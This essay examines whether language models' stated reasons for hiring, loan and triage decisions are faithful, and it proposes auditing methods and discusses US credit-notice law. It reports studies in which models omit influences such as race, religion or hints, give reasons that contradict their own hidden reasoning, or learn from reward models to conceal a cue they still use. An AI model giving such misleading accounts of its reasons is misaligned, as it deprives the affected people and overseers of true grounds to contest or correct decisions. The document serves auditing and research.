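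Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of an emergency and advises the patient to see a doctor within two days. That advice makes sense only if a missed emergency is less than about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency room. Few doctors would accept that ratio, but the patient would never see it. The stated rationale would probably be that the risk is low, which makes a choice about acceptable risk look like a medical finding.

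A single mismatch could also mean that the model's recommendation doesn't rest on the probability it stated. It takes many cases to tell the two explanations apart. If one threshold reproduces nearly all of the model's decisions, its stated probabilities are at least consistent with its advice, and its explanation leaves out how it weighs different kinds of mistakes. If the model refers some patients at 20% and sends others home at 40%, the stated probability explains neither decision well. In this study, a single threshold reproduced most of the models' choices. That doesn't prove faithfulness, since a stated probability and a recommendation can agree without one having produced the other.

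The researchers applied this to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of clear emergencies in an earlier test. They couldn't access that version, so they tested GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used. GPT-5-mini's probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Much of the danger therefore seems to have come from an unstated preference against sending people to hospital. But that preference can't be the whole explanation, because the service also did worse than any single threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict.

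The same two questions could help show which part of a decision a patient's demographics influence. If changing the patient's race changes the recommendation but not the stated probability, race may be affecting how much risk the model accepts for that patient. If the probability also changes, race may be affecting the medical assessment. Yamin and colleagues did not report this comparison or score any rationales, but their cases vary race and sex and they published the models' full responses, so someone could test this now.

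### When should a patient's background matter?

Auditors can fairly assume that a name should make no difference to a hiring decision, but they can't assume the same about age or sex in triage. A woman of childbearing age with severe abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, and a fever that is minor in an adult can be an emergency in a newborn.

Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Lee and colleagues assumed that sex and race should never change a rating, because the Emergency Severity Index has no explicit rules for either, though they accept that sex can sometimes justify a different decision. *EQUITRIAGE* created gender-swapped versions of more than 9,300 emergency records but excluded 22 sex-linked cases from the comparison. Aljohani and colleagues call every change "counterfactual sensitivity" and use "potential bias" only for changes without a clinical justification.

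That distinction affects how to read some of their largest results. A line about safety concerns at home raised the original Qwen model's urgency rating in 33% of cases. That could be the right response for a child with an unexplained injury, but it probably isn't a reason to see a child with an ear infection sooner, even if it is a reason to call a social worker. Lacking insurance doesn't make a patient sicker, but an uninsured patient may have put off seeking help. If so, the delay is the medically relevant fact, and the model should check for it directly instead of inferring it from insurance status.

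In a better test, the auditor would first ask clinicians which details should matter for each type of complaint. The auditor could then check whether sex changes the rating for abdominal pain, where it may be relevant, but not for a sprained wrist. An equal effect on both ratings would be hard to justify medically.

The rationales need checking even when the detail that influenced the decision is relevant. Suppose a model rates a woman with abdominal pain as more urgent because she might be pregnant, but gives only "severe pain" as the reason. The rating may be right, but a nurse who knows she has had a hysterectomy can't correct the model's assumption, because the rationale doesn't mention pregnancy. The model could have given the same reason if it had raised her urgency because of an irrelevant association with her name.

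Checking urgency ratings against patients' later outcomes doesn't rule out an effect of gender either. *EQUITRIAGE* compared ratings with whether patients were later admitted to hospital, and found that ratings could be well calibrated within each gender and still shift in a consistent direction when only the patient's gender changed.

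## How can a neutral-sounding reason stand in for a protected characteristic?

Few of the rationales quoted so far mention race, sex or religion. They cite debts, test scores, experience and the format of a CV, and most of what they cite is in the file. Such reasons can still stand in for a protected characteristic. The model may infer the characteristic from a neutral fact, apply a criterion that disadvantages one group more than another, or weigh the same fact differently for different people.

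### Three mechanisms

Suppose an applicant has a career gap of *f* years. In simplified form, the gap could lower the applicant's score in any of these ways:

| Mechanism | Points lost | Do a man and a woman with the same gap lose the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated criterion | *w* × *f* | Yes |
| Inferred trait | *w* × *f* + *v* × (how strongly the gap suggests a mother) | Only if nothing else in the file reveals their sex |
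| Shifting weight | *w* × *f*, with a different *w* for men and women | No |

A criterion that correlates with a protected characteristic is the hardest to catch by testing explanations, because the explanation may be faithful. If the model marks down every applicant with a career gap and gives the gap as the reason, changing a woman's name on the file to a man's won't change the decision. Women may still be marked down more often, since more of them take time off to raise children. An auditor has to compare the results of real male and female applicants to see this.

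A model that infers a trait from a fact is reacting to what the fact suggests about the applicant. Models may have inferred race this way from the college affiliations in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, and a reader couldn't tell from a rationale citing "educational background" whether the model had responded to the college's teaching or to its students' race. A tester can separate the two by changing what the fact suggests while keeping its practical meaning the same. If a model marks an applicant down more for two years of parental leave than for two years of travel, the length of the gap can't be the only reason.

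Vague criteria such as "communication style" are harder to classify. In Chen and Xiao's rewriting experiment, polishing the prose alone changed 40.4% of one small model's verdicts (Qwen2.5-7B), and padding the CVs with redundant text changed 25.2%. A rationale that cited communication style in such a case could be faithful, but the style might depend on whether the applicant had help or was writing in a second language.

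"Cultural fit" is even vaguer, because it isn't listed on a CV. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements, with the same job title in each pair. One advertisement promised equal opportunity and structured evaluation, while the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Six small models rated how well each job suited candidates who were identical except for a stated race.

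The second wording lowered the ratings of non-White candidates, with rank-biserial correlations of 0.65 to 0.76, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the two sets of ratings don't overlap. A follow-up test identified the explicit racial label as the main cause, so the effect might be much smaller with names alone. The result still suggests how a vague criterion can let a protected trait affect ratings, because the model has to judge "fit" from something, and race was the only thing that differed between the candidates.

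The phrases came from the sociologist Lauren Rivera's research on elite professional firms. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi summarise it, interviewers favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities and manner, and called this organisational fit.

### One debt ratio, two verdicts

In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to give the same debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments, different weight in two versions of an application. Both were from a man called Miguel Garcia, and they differed only in a sentence about his religion. The model rejected one version and approved the other. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the ratio was an insurmountable problem, while its stated reason for the approval was that his creditworthiness outweighed the ratio, and neither rationale cited religion.

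Garcia's ratio is high and his credit is good, so a loan officer who checked either rationale against the file would find no mistake. The rationales differ only on whether good credit makes up for high debt, which is a judgement the officer can't settle from the file.

A small difference in standards could produce the 3.7-point advantage that minority religions had across the 2,500 applications. Suppose, for illustration, that the model accepted debt ratios up to 45% from applicants of a majority religion and up to 47% from applicants of a minority religion. If 3.7% of applicants had ratios between those limits, approval rates would differ by 3.7 points. Everyone else would receive the same decision under either religion, and each refusal between the limits would look like ordinary caution about debt.

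Religion's mention rate in the flipped pairs was only 12.4%, but the detector used to measure it doesn't recognise indirect references, such as one to an activity associated with a religion. Some of the other responses may therefore have alluded to religion in a way a knowledgeable reader would notice.

The contradiction between Garcia's two rationales is also weaker evidence than it looks. Of the estimated 355 flips, roughly 224 favoured the minority religion and 131 went the other way. If the 131 were noise, about as many of the 224 probably were too, so religion would explain only about two in five of the 224. A random flip could easily come with the same two rationales, because debt is the obvious reason to refuse this applicant and good credit the obvious reason to approve him. The evidence that religion mattered is the imbalance across all 355 flips.

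### Shifting criteria in people

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports a similar pattern in people, based on six studies of hiring and college admissions. The paper uses "casuistry" to mean justifying a biased choice with a more acceptable criterion.

Payne and Cameron (2010), in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, describe an experiment in which participants chose a construction foreman from a set of CVs. Two candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. The researchers randomly varied which of these two CVs belonged to a man and which to a woman. Most participants chose the man. They generally cited education as their reason, but when the woman had more education, they cited experience.

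The preference didn't always favour the traditionally advantaged group. *The Judgment Bias Task*, by Axt, Nguyen and Nosek, describes the admissions experiment, in which participants chose between a Black and a White applicant with different strengths and favoured the Black applicant whichever strengths that applicant had.

No single participant's choice in these experiments could show a contradiction, because someone who chose an experienced man over an educated woman may always have valued experience more. Researchers can detect the switch between criteria only by comparing people who saw different versions.

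In one study in *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants evaluated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other had more formal education. Participants rated whichever qualities the man had as more important for the job, but they did not invent strengths for him or overlook the woman's. When participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the flexible criteria helped cause the biased choice and were not just an excuse for it.

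In a later paper with similar findings, *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), participants' level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified the choice. In the second study, such justifications also arose while participants were still evaluating the candidates, so they weren't simply strategic or after the fact.

This makes the stated reason hard to classify as true or false. If a participant came to value education because the man had more of it, then education did affect the choice. "He was better educated" is therefore accurate, but it leaves out that the participant would have given education less weight if the woman had had more of it. Asking the participant afterwards may not help, because Payne and Cameron report that making decisions this way impaired people's memory of the criteria they had used.

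The same could be true of a model that reasons before it answers. A sentence about Garcia's religion might lead it to write that his debt is insurmountable, and Darnell Wright's name might lead it to write "limited depth". Those words could then lead to the refusal. The similarity to people is only in this pattern of reasons, and doesn't show that a model wants to appear unbiased, as some of the participants presumably did.

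### Do some groups get better explanations?

A model might also give different groups different kinds of explanation for the same decision. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested this with five models and 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details. The prompt stated the decision and asked the model to explain it. Veldanda reports significant differences (p < 10⁻⁶²) on all eight measures, which covered features such as length, tone, hedging and vocabulary.

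Those p-values show very little. They come from a test of whether the median absolute difference between the two explanations was above zero. Absolute differences are never negative, so almost any two texts that aren't identical would pass. Two names from the same group might have produced differences just as large, but the study did not include that comparison.

Differences in a consistent direction are more informative, but much smaller. On average, explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, although this is based on only 40 pairs from eight scenarios. The average racial difference in length, about two words, was not significant. Neither tone nor the use of specialist terms, a possible sign of specificity, differed consistently for any group.

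Qwen3 32B also contributed far more than the other models to the overall gap in length. Its two explanations differed by an average of 74 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. The set-up may partly explain this, because it limited responses to 512 tokens (words or word fragments). Veldanda removed any visible reasoning before measuring the explanations, so if Qwen3 had used most of its tokens on reasoning, little explanation would have remained.

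These results cannot show whether the explanations were faithful, because the models hadn't made the decisions they were explaining. The study's "faithfulness proxy" measures how much a model's explanation for a decision differs from its explanation for the opposite decision. But a model could write two very different explanations without either reflecting how it would decide. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain decisions equally well for everyone, reduced the group differences on this measure by 78% to 95%. Veldanda acknowledges that equally generic explanations for everyone would produce the same result.

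Even when a model makes the decision, the length and tone of its explanation don't reliably indicate whether the explanation is faithful. A list of five reasons for refusing one applicant might include three that had no influence, while a list of two for refusing another might be complete. The difference still matters to the applicants, because the one given two reasons has less to correct or contest. If the difference persists over repeated runs, it shows that the demographic cue is affecting what the model writes, so it is worth testing whether the cue affects the decision too.

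### How to detect shifting criteria

An auditor can begin by listing the criteria cited in the rationales for many counterfactual pairs and noting whether each counted for or against the applicant. Whoever does this should see the rationales with names and other demographic cues removed. Suppose the debt ratio counts against applicants in 300 rationales for one version of the files and 240 for the other. That would suggest a shift if the difference is larger than that between two runs of the same version.

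The next step is to estimate how much weight each criterion has in the decisions themselves, since citing a criterion more often doesn't prove that it counts for more. With one criterion and two groups, A and B, a standard model is:

log-odds of approval = *a* + *bx* + *g*(*c* + *dx*)

Here *x* is the debt ratio, and *g* is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If *d* is not zero, debt has a different weight for group B. If only *c* differs from zero, the model is stricter or more lenient with group B whatever their debts. The following invented approval rates show how similar these can look:

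| Debt ratio | Group A | Group B, if debt counts for more | Group B, if the model is stricter overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| 40% | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| 70% | 13% | 7% | 9% |

The auditor needs files with low and high ratios as well, because the two explanations for group B's lower approval rate can't be distinguished at a ratio of 40%. If the model is stricter with group B overall, it gives debt the same weight in both groups, and the rationale "debt too high" may be just the most convenient reason for refusing people it would have refused less often had they been in group A.

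Axt and colleagues developed a way to measure this kind of overall strictness in people. They invented 64 applicants to an honour society, each with two grade averages, a rating for recommendation letters and an interview score. On a common scale, half the applicants totalled 13 points and half totalled 14. Participants had to weigh the four criteria equally and accept about half the applicants. They also saw a photograph of each applicant, which was supposed to be irrelevant. Across nine studies, participants were more lenient towards attractive people and members of their own group, sometimes without intending to be or believing they had been.

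Because the researchers know which applicants are stronger, they can separate strictness from the ability to judge quality. Let *H* be the share of stronger applicants accepted and *F* the share of weaker ones accepted, and let *z* convert each share into a score on the standard normal curve. Then:

- ability to tell them apart = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- strictness = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Suppose a model accepts 70% of the stronger applicants and 40% of the weaker ones in group A, but 60% and 30% in group B. Its ability to tell stronger from weaker applicants is 0.78 in both groups, but its strictness is −0.14 for group A and +0.14 for group B. The model judges quality equally well in both groups but holds group B to a higher standard.

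Finally, the auditor can apply the rationale for one file to its counterpart and ask whether the decision would still follow. Both of Garcia's files contain the same debts and credit record, so the reason for refusing him in one applies equally to the other. That would be true of any counterfactual pair that received different decisions, even if noise caused the difference, so this test alone can't show that the protected characteristic did.

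Checking whether the model applies the same reason to other applicants reveals more. If a ratio of 48% rules out someone with good credit, the model should also refuse others with similar credit and ratios of 48% or more. If it refuses 80% of them when their files signal a majority religion and 65% when the same files signal a minority one, it is applying the stated reason unequally. If it refuses only half of them in both versions, the reason is a poor guide to its decisions, but there is no sign that religion is responsible.

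When the model reasons before answering, the auditor can also paste its reasoning from one file into the other and let the model finish from there, much as Zaman and Srivastava did to trace the influence of hints. If the text about insurmountable debt leads to refusal under either religion, religion probably acted earlier, by changing what the model wrote about the debt. If approval still depends on religion when the reasoning is the same, religion is also affecting the answer directly.

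### What if the criterion is relevant?

A criterion can correlate with a protected characteristic and still be sensible to consider. Lenders look at debt ratios because people with heavy debts are more likely to miss payments, and employers have good reasons to care about communication. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some of the influences they found may be legitimate criteria that the models didn't mention.

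When a criterion correlates with a protected characteristic, the most useful evidence is whether it still predicts the outcome the organisation cares about after accounting for the other facts in the file. Suppose 9% of borrowers with high debt ratios default, compared with 4% of other borrowers. That supports using the ratio, unless the gap disappears among borrowers with similar incomes and credit records. Likewise, to justify preferring formally written applications, a lender would need to show that formal writers repay more reliably than casual writers with the same finances.

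This evidence can be hard to collect, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The lender could approve a random sample of borderline applicants and track whether they repay. If a criterion is vague, the organisation first has to decide what it means. An employer could replace "communication style" with a short writing task that resembles the job, have people mark it without seeing names, and check whether the model's comments agree with the marks.

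The relevance of a criterion does not justify giving it different weight for different groups. If a high debt ratio predicts default, it is a reason to refuse both versions of Garcia's application. To defend treating them differently, the lender would need evidence that the same ratio predicts a different risk of default for people of different religions. In an employment case, applying a criterion to only one group can also be evidence of pretext, meaning that the stated reason was not the real one.

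Even evidence that groups really differ would not settle whether a decision-maker should use that difference. Payne and Cameron discuss an argument by Arkes and Tetlock, who questioned whether psychologists should call an association "prejudice" if it reflects familiar stereotypes and statistical base rates. Payne and Cameron reply that a belief can be statistically defensible and still wrong to act on, because the harm falls on someone else. Their example is an innocent driver whom the police stop because of a racial profile. He can reasonably expect them to judge him on his own conduct.

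## Why do models leave out what influenced them?

A model that rejects Darnell Wright for "limited depth" may have reached that decision before it wrote the reason. It may have written the kind of reason recruiters usually give, or training may have taught it not to mention race. It may also have no way to detect that his name affected the decision. These explanations could all be true at once, and most of the evidence for them comes from tasks other than screening.

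### Deciding first, explaining later

To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer calculates for each word. They average the lists from cases that ended in "yes" and subtract the average for cases that ended in "no". The result is called a direction. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". The direction would be (2, −1). To score a list, researchers multiply it by the direction, number by number, and add the results. The "yes" average scores 5 and the "no" average scores 0. A new case at (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the model will probably answer "yes".

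Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. Subtracting the direction once moves the new case to (0.5, 2), which scores −1. If the model then answers "no", the subtraction changed its answer.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did both with five small models, measuring the activations just before the reasoning began. On questions about whether social behaviour was acceptable, the direction scored at least 0.99 at separating the eventual "yes" and "no" answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped accuracy most, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

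Steering along the direction changed answers more often than equally strong steering in an unrelated direction. The reasoning often changed to match the new answer. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the model gave an answer that did not follow from it.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in two reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. The decision was usually predictable before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. One model, when asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, normally explained that it could not. When steered towards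 using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

But models do not always decide early. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a model's activations to predict whether it would choose to act. For at least the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the activations predicted the decision little better than the text alone. By the end, the score for predictions from activations had risen from under 0.7 to 0.976. Cox and colleagues also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

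When screening CVs, a model may decide before it writes its reasons or while it writes them. It can judge a CV without any written reasoning, so an early decision is possible. But in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, asking for brief reasoning made Gemini accept far more candidates, so the CV alone did not determine many of its decisions. The request itself may have made Gemini more lenient before it wrote anything.

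If bias acts before the reasoning, a biased answer could follow reasoning that looks fair. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in five small models, using questions that invite stereotyped answers. Another model judged whether each chain of thought was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias.

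That figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the models' answers were disconnected from their reasoning. The researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, and two yes-or-no measures cannot correlate perfectly when one is more common than the other. If 10% of the reasoning and 30% of the answers were biased, the correlation could not exceed 0.51, even if every piece of biased reasoning led to a biased answer. Giving the models their own unbiased reasoning also made their answers less biased, so the reasoning had some influence.

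Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, used classifiers to label more than 27,000 chains of thought about gender. Openly biased statements were one of several patterns that accompanied biased answers. In others, the model contradicted its own reasoning or misread the question, so searching the reasoning for prejudice would miss those cases.

Even if a model decides early, that doesn't explain why it mentions some influences and leaves out others. In the hiring test by Arcuschin and colleagues, a model cited location in every pair where location changed the decision. If a model can cite location after deciding, it could in principle cite a name too.

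### Race, gender and disability inside the model

Models seem to represent an applicant's race even when their rationales omit it. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) looked for race in the activations of models making admissions and hiring decisions. It transplanted the activations thought to carry race from one application to another and checked whether the decision changed as predicted. For a Llama model, the prediction was right up to 72% of the time at the last word of the prompt, so information about race was available where the model begins its answer. At many other places in the prompt, the prediction did no better than chance.

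In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) asked whether demographic details change a model's internal estimate of a person even when its behaviour looks unbiased. They built an "expertise" direction by subtracting the average activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for sentences claiming long study. They gave three small models professional questions from people who mentioned their gender, race or income. Scores along this direction varied more between groups than the reading level of the answers did.

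The paper concludes that models can hold biases that tests of behaviour miss, but its results are inconsistent. One caption reports no significant differences by gender or race on the professional questions. For hiring, the main text describes internal differences between groups, while the appendix reports no significant differences in either hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-9B, the average expertise score ranged only from 67.01 for Black men to 67.28 for white men. The hiring test used 111 CVs, and the margins of error on the Gemma models' hiring rates were about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the test was too small to rule out a modest gap in behaviour.

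In the same experiment, steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the expertise direction can change decisions. But without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so something else must normally separate the two groups. To show that race affects hiring through a model's estimate of expertise, researchers would need to show that changing a candidate's name changes the estimate, and that preventing this change removes the name's effect on the decision.

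Wang and colleagues traced how training changed the effect of demographic labels inside the model. They changed one candidate's label, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the activations at each layer towards choosing that candidate. They averaged the result over 1,770 pairs of candidates, then compared an instruction-trained model with its earlier version.

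In Olmo-3-32B, training made little difference in the early layers. By the last layer, it had shifted the effect by +0.440 for Black candidates and +0.267 for women, but by −0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disabled candidates was slightly positive but the smallest of the three.

Wang and colleagues link this to the training data. In the safety portion of Olmo's data, content advocating equality was 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This suggests a link, but three groups are too few to establish the cause, and the researchers did not retrain the model on different data. Because the models gave no reasons, the study cannot show whether training changed what they disclose.

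### Learning which reasons are acceptable

Developers often train models using a reward model, a second model that scores responses according to what people prefer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that the reward model receives only the text of a response, with no information about what caused the answer. If it penalises the use of a certain cue, the penalty falls only on responses that mention using it. The reward model in the study gave higher scores, on average, to responses that did not acknowledge the cue. Training on those scores can teach a model to stop mentioning the cue while still using it.

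*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a related split between the statements a model agrees with and the associations it makes. After Llama 3 70B was trained to be safe and helpful, its agreement with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when it had to match words with "black" or "white", the share of stereotyped matches rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Tests on a smaller version suggested that the trained model treated "black" as a colour, so its safeguards about race did not apply.

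This failure to notice race probably does not explain the omissions in hiring. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model did represent race, and the share of stereotyped responses fell to 38.5%. That is below the neutral 50%, so the model now went against the stereotype more often than with it, as many recent models do when they screen CVs.

A taboo on mentioning race and gender also can't explain every omission. The larger Gemma model seldom cited tone when a change of writing style reversed its loan decision, yet lenders have no obvious reason to be embarrassed about preferring formal prose. Either training discourages models from citing more than just race and gender, or models also omit some influences for reasons unrelated to whether citing them is acceptable.

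### When the hidden reasoning mentions the cue

Sometimes the model has already written the influence down. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, returned to his quiz experiment, took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the hint, and searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to it:

| Where the hint's words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
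| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share in the top row ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. These figures probably overstate how often models give misleading reasons. The reasoning was usually thousands of words long, so a word like "source" or "pattern" could appear by chance. Many of the visible answers were just a letter, which omits the hint but gives no false reason.

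Some answers contradicted the model's own reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked about diabetic patients with catheters, its reasoning supported the correct option, that high blood sugar encourages infection. Its visible answer instead defended the hinted option, with an argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

Young hypothesises that training may cause this gap by rewarding correct final answers without rewarding reasoning that matches them. Embarrassment, or a trained equivalent of it, could explain only part of the pattern. It could explain why models hid a hint from unauthorised access more often than a professor's opinion (62.7% against 38.7%), but not why they most often hid a hint that they had chosen the same answer before (72.2%), since there is little to be embarrassed about in that.

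None of these mechanisms requires an intention to deceive. A model can learn that certain sentences earn higher scores without representing the reader as someone to mislead, and it can repeat a customary reason without concealing a truer one. Intent is harder to judge when the model's reasoning plans an omission. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would not state that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". The omission was deliberate in the sense that the model wrote a plan and followed it, although its stated aim was clarity.

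### Do people know their own reasons?

Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar gap in people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

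Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using shared ideas about what usually causes such choices. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. Language models learn from text full of these shared ideas, so a model could write "limited depth" because that is how people explain rejections.

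No study has tested this explanation directly, but the comparison by Mayne and colleagues resembles the test with outsiders. In that comparison, explanations from unrelated models helped predict a model's decisions almost as well as the model's own explanations did. The small advantage of a model's own explanations also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not write hidden reasoning, so it cannot come only from models rereading that reasoning.

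Other experiments suggest that models have some access to what drives their decisions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of invented people who gave random weights to five features of each option. The training examples showed only the choices, and because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from common sense. When asked in a separate session, the trained models could report the weights to some extent, whereas untrained models' guesses were close to random.

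*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model may instead be retrieving a fact stored during training, such as "this person cares most about price", without observing how it makes a decision. On choices where the researchers had not set the weights, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for the smaller model, rising to about 0.7 after training in self-description. Such partial access might let a model report that experience mattered a lot, but not that a name shifted the odds slightly. Even a model that could inspect its own activations would have only those from Darnell's file, and would have to infer what it would have done with Daniel's.

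The analogy with people fails in several ways. A shopper's explanation comes after the choice, but a model's reasoning can come before the answer and change it. The shoppers seem to have been unaware of the effect of position, whereas Young's models often wrote the hint down and then left it out. If models give human-sounding reasons because they learned them from people, the resemblance is not evidence that the underlying process is the same. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted psychological tests of unconscious bias for models but explicitly declined to infer that models and people share mechanisms.

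Models are also much easier to study than people. A tester can give a model the same CV a thousand times and change only the name, whereas a shopper who is shown the same stockings again will remember the first choice.

### Tests that nobody has run on applications

Researchers have found demographic effects inside models that screen applicants, but they have not established why the rationales omit them. These tests on counterfactual pairs could help separate the explanations:

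| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision comes first | Measure the "yes" direction before the reasoning begins, then swap the reasoning between the two files | The name has already shifted the score, and swapping the reasoning rarely changes the decision |
| The model repeats customary reasons | Ask an unrelated model to explain the same decisions | Both models cite the same factors, even when their decisions depend on different ones |
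| Training discourages mention | Train copies of a model with and without a penalty for mentioning race | The penalty lowers the mention rate but not the name's effect |
| The model lacks usable access | Train models to give a cue different known weights, then reward accurate reports of it | Reports on new cases still do not track the weights |

The comparison between hidden reasoning and visible answers would be the easiest to extend to hiring. An auditor could run the Wright files through an open-weight reasoning model and check whether race appears in the hidden reasoning but not in the explanation shown to the recruiter. If race appears in neither, reading the hidden reasoning would not have exposed its influence.

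## Can a model's own explanation satisfy a legal duty to give reasons?

A US lender that turns down a consumer's loan application must give the actual reasons for its decision. A model's explanation can satisfy that duty if it is accurate, but nobody can tell whether it is accurate just by reading it. European law also requires an explanation of the actual decision, but defines the duty less precisely. American employers rarely have to give rejected applicants a reason.

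### What a US lender must disclose

Congress added the notice requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant the specific, principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or missed the passing score.

The official commentary to the regulation requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring faithfulness. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A rationale can therefore break the rules in both ways that researchers test for, by citing something that had no influence or by omitting something that did.

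The first kind of breach is easy to recognise once someone has tested the model. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her debts but gives "short employment history" as the reason. The notice is wrong even if her employment history is short, because the model would still have refused her if it were long.

Omission is harder, because the lender has to disclose only the principal reasons. Suppose a lender scores applicants in points, comparing each with someone who only just passes. One applicant loses 12 points for her debts, 6 for a short employment history and 4 for writing her application informally, and gains 19 for her income. She ends up 3 points short, so she would have got the loan if she had written more formally. But a notice with two reasons would list her debts and short employment history, which lost her more points, and it would probably be lawful.

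A changed decision in a counterfactual pair proves that the cue was enough to change the outcome for this applicant. Even a small factor can do that when an applicant is close to the threshold, so the change doesn't by itself prove that a notice was defective. To show a breach, the applicant would need evidence that the omitted factor was among the largest in the decision.

Religion is different, because a lender may not count it against an applicant at all. If Miguel Garcia lost his loan because of his religion, the lender broke the law whatever its notice said, and an accurate notice would have admitted it. Shanklin and colleagues cite legislative history in which Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. That expectation made sense for a loan officer, who would have to lie on the form to hide a refusal based on religion. But if a model gives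 "debt too high" as the reason for such a refusal, the officer can pass it on in good faith, without knowing it is false.

There is also some doubt about which part of the commentary applies to a language model. Regulation B distinguishes scoring systems, which lenders derive from statistics on past borrowers, from "judgmental" systems, which include all others. A general-purpose model that reads an application and answers "approve" or "reject" is probably a judgmental system unless the lender has validated it statistically. For judgmental systems, the commentary refers to the factors actually reviewed by "the person making the decision", but there may be no such person when a model makes the decision.

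I doubt a lender would then succeed in arguing that the express ban on leaving out a principal reason applies only to scoring systems.

A list of the principal reasons must include all of them, and the general requirement of accuracy applies to both kinds of system.

### Which reasons are the principal ones?

To test how far the law answers this question, Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. The procedure works on conventional scoring models, where every fact in the file is a number. It groups related facts into factors, such as credit history, and compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve. It then divides the difference between their scores among the factors and reports the factors with the largest shares.

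The choice of reference applicant can change the answer. Imagine a model in which each percentage point of debt ratio adds 0.05 to an applicant's log-odds of default, and each missing year of credit history adds 0.2. The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 45% and four years of history:

| Reference applicant | Due to debt | Due to short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just passes: 40% debt, 5 years | 0.25 | 0.20 | Debt |
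| Very strong: 20% debt, 15 years | 1.25 | 2.20 | Short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law favours comparing a refused applicant with one who just passes. They reason that a notice explains why the lender refused her rather than approved her, and should show where she fell short of qualifying. One of the commentary's two sample methods also compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allowed for such a comparison, but their example used a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

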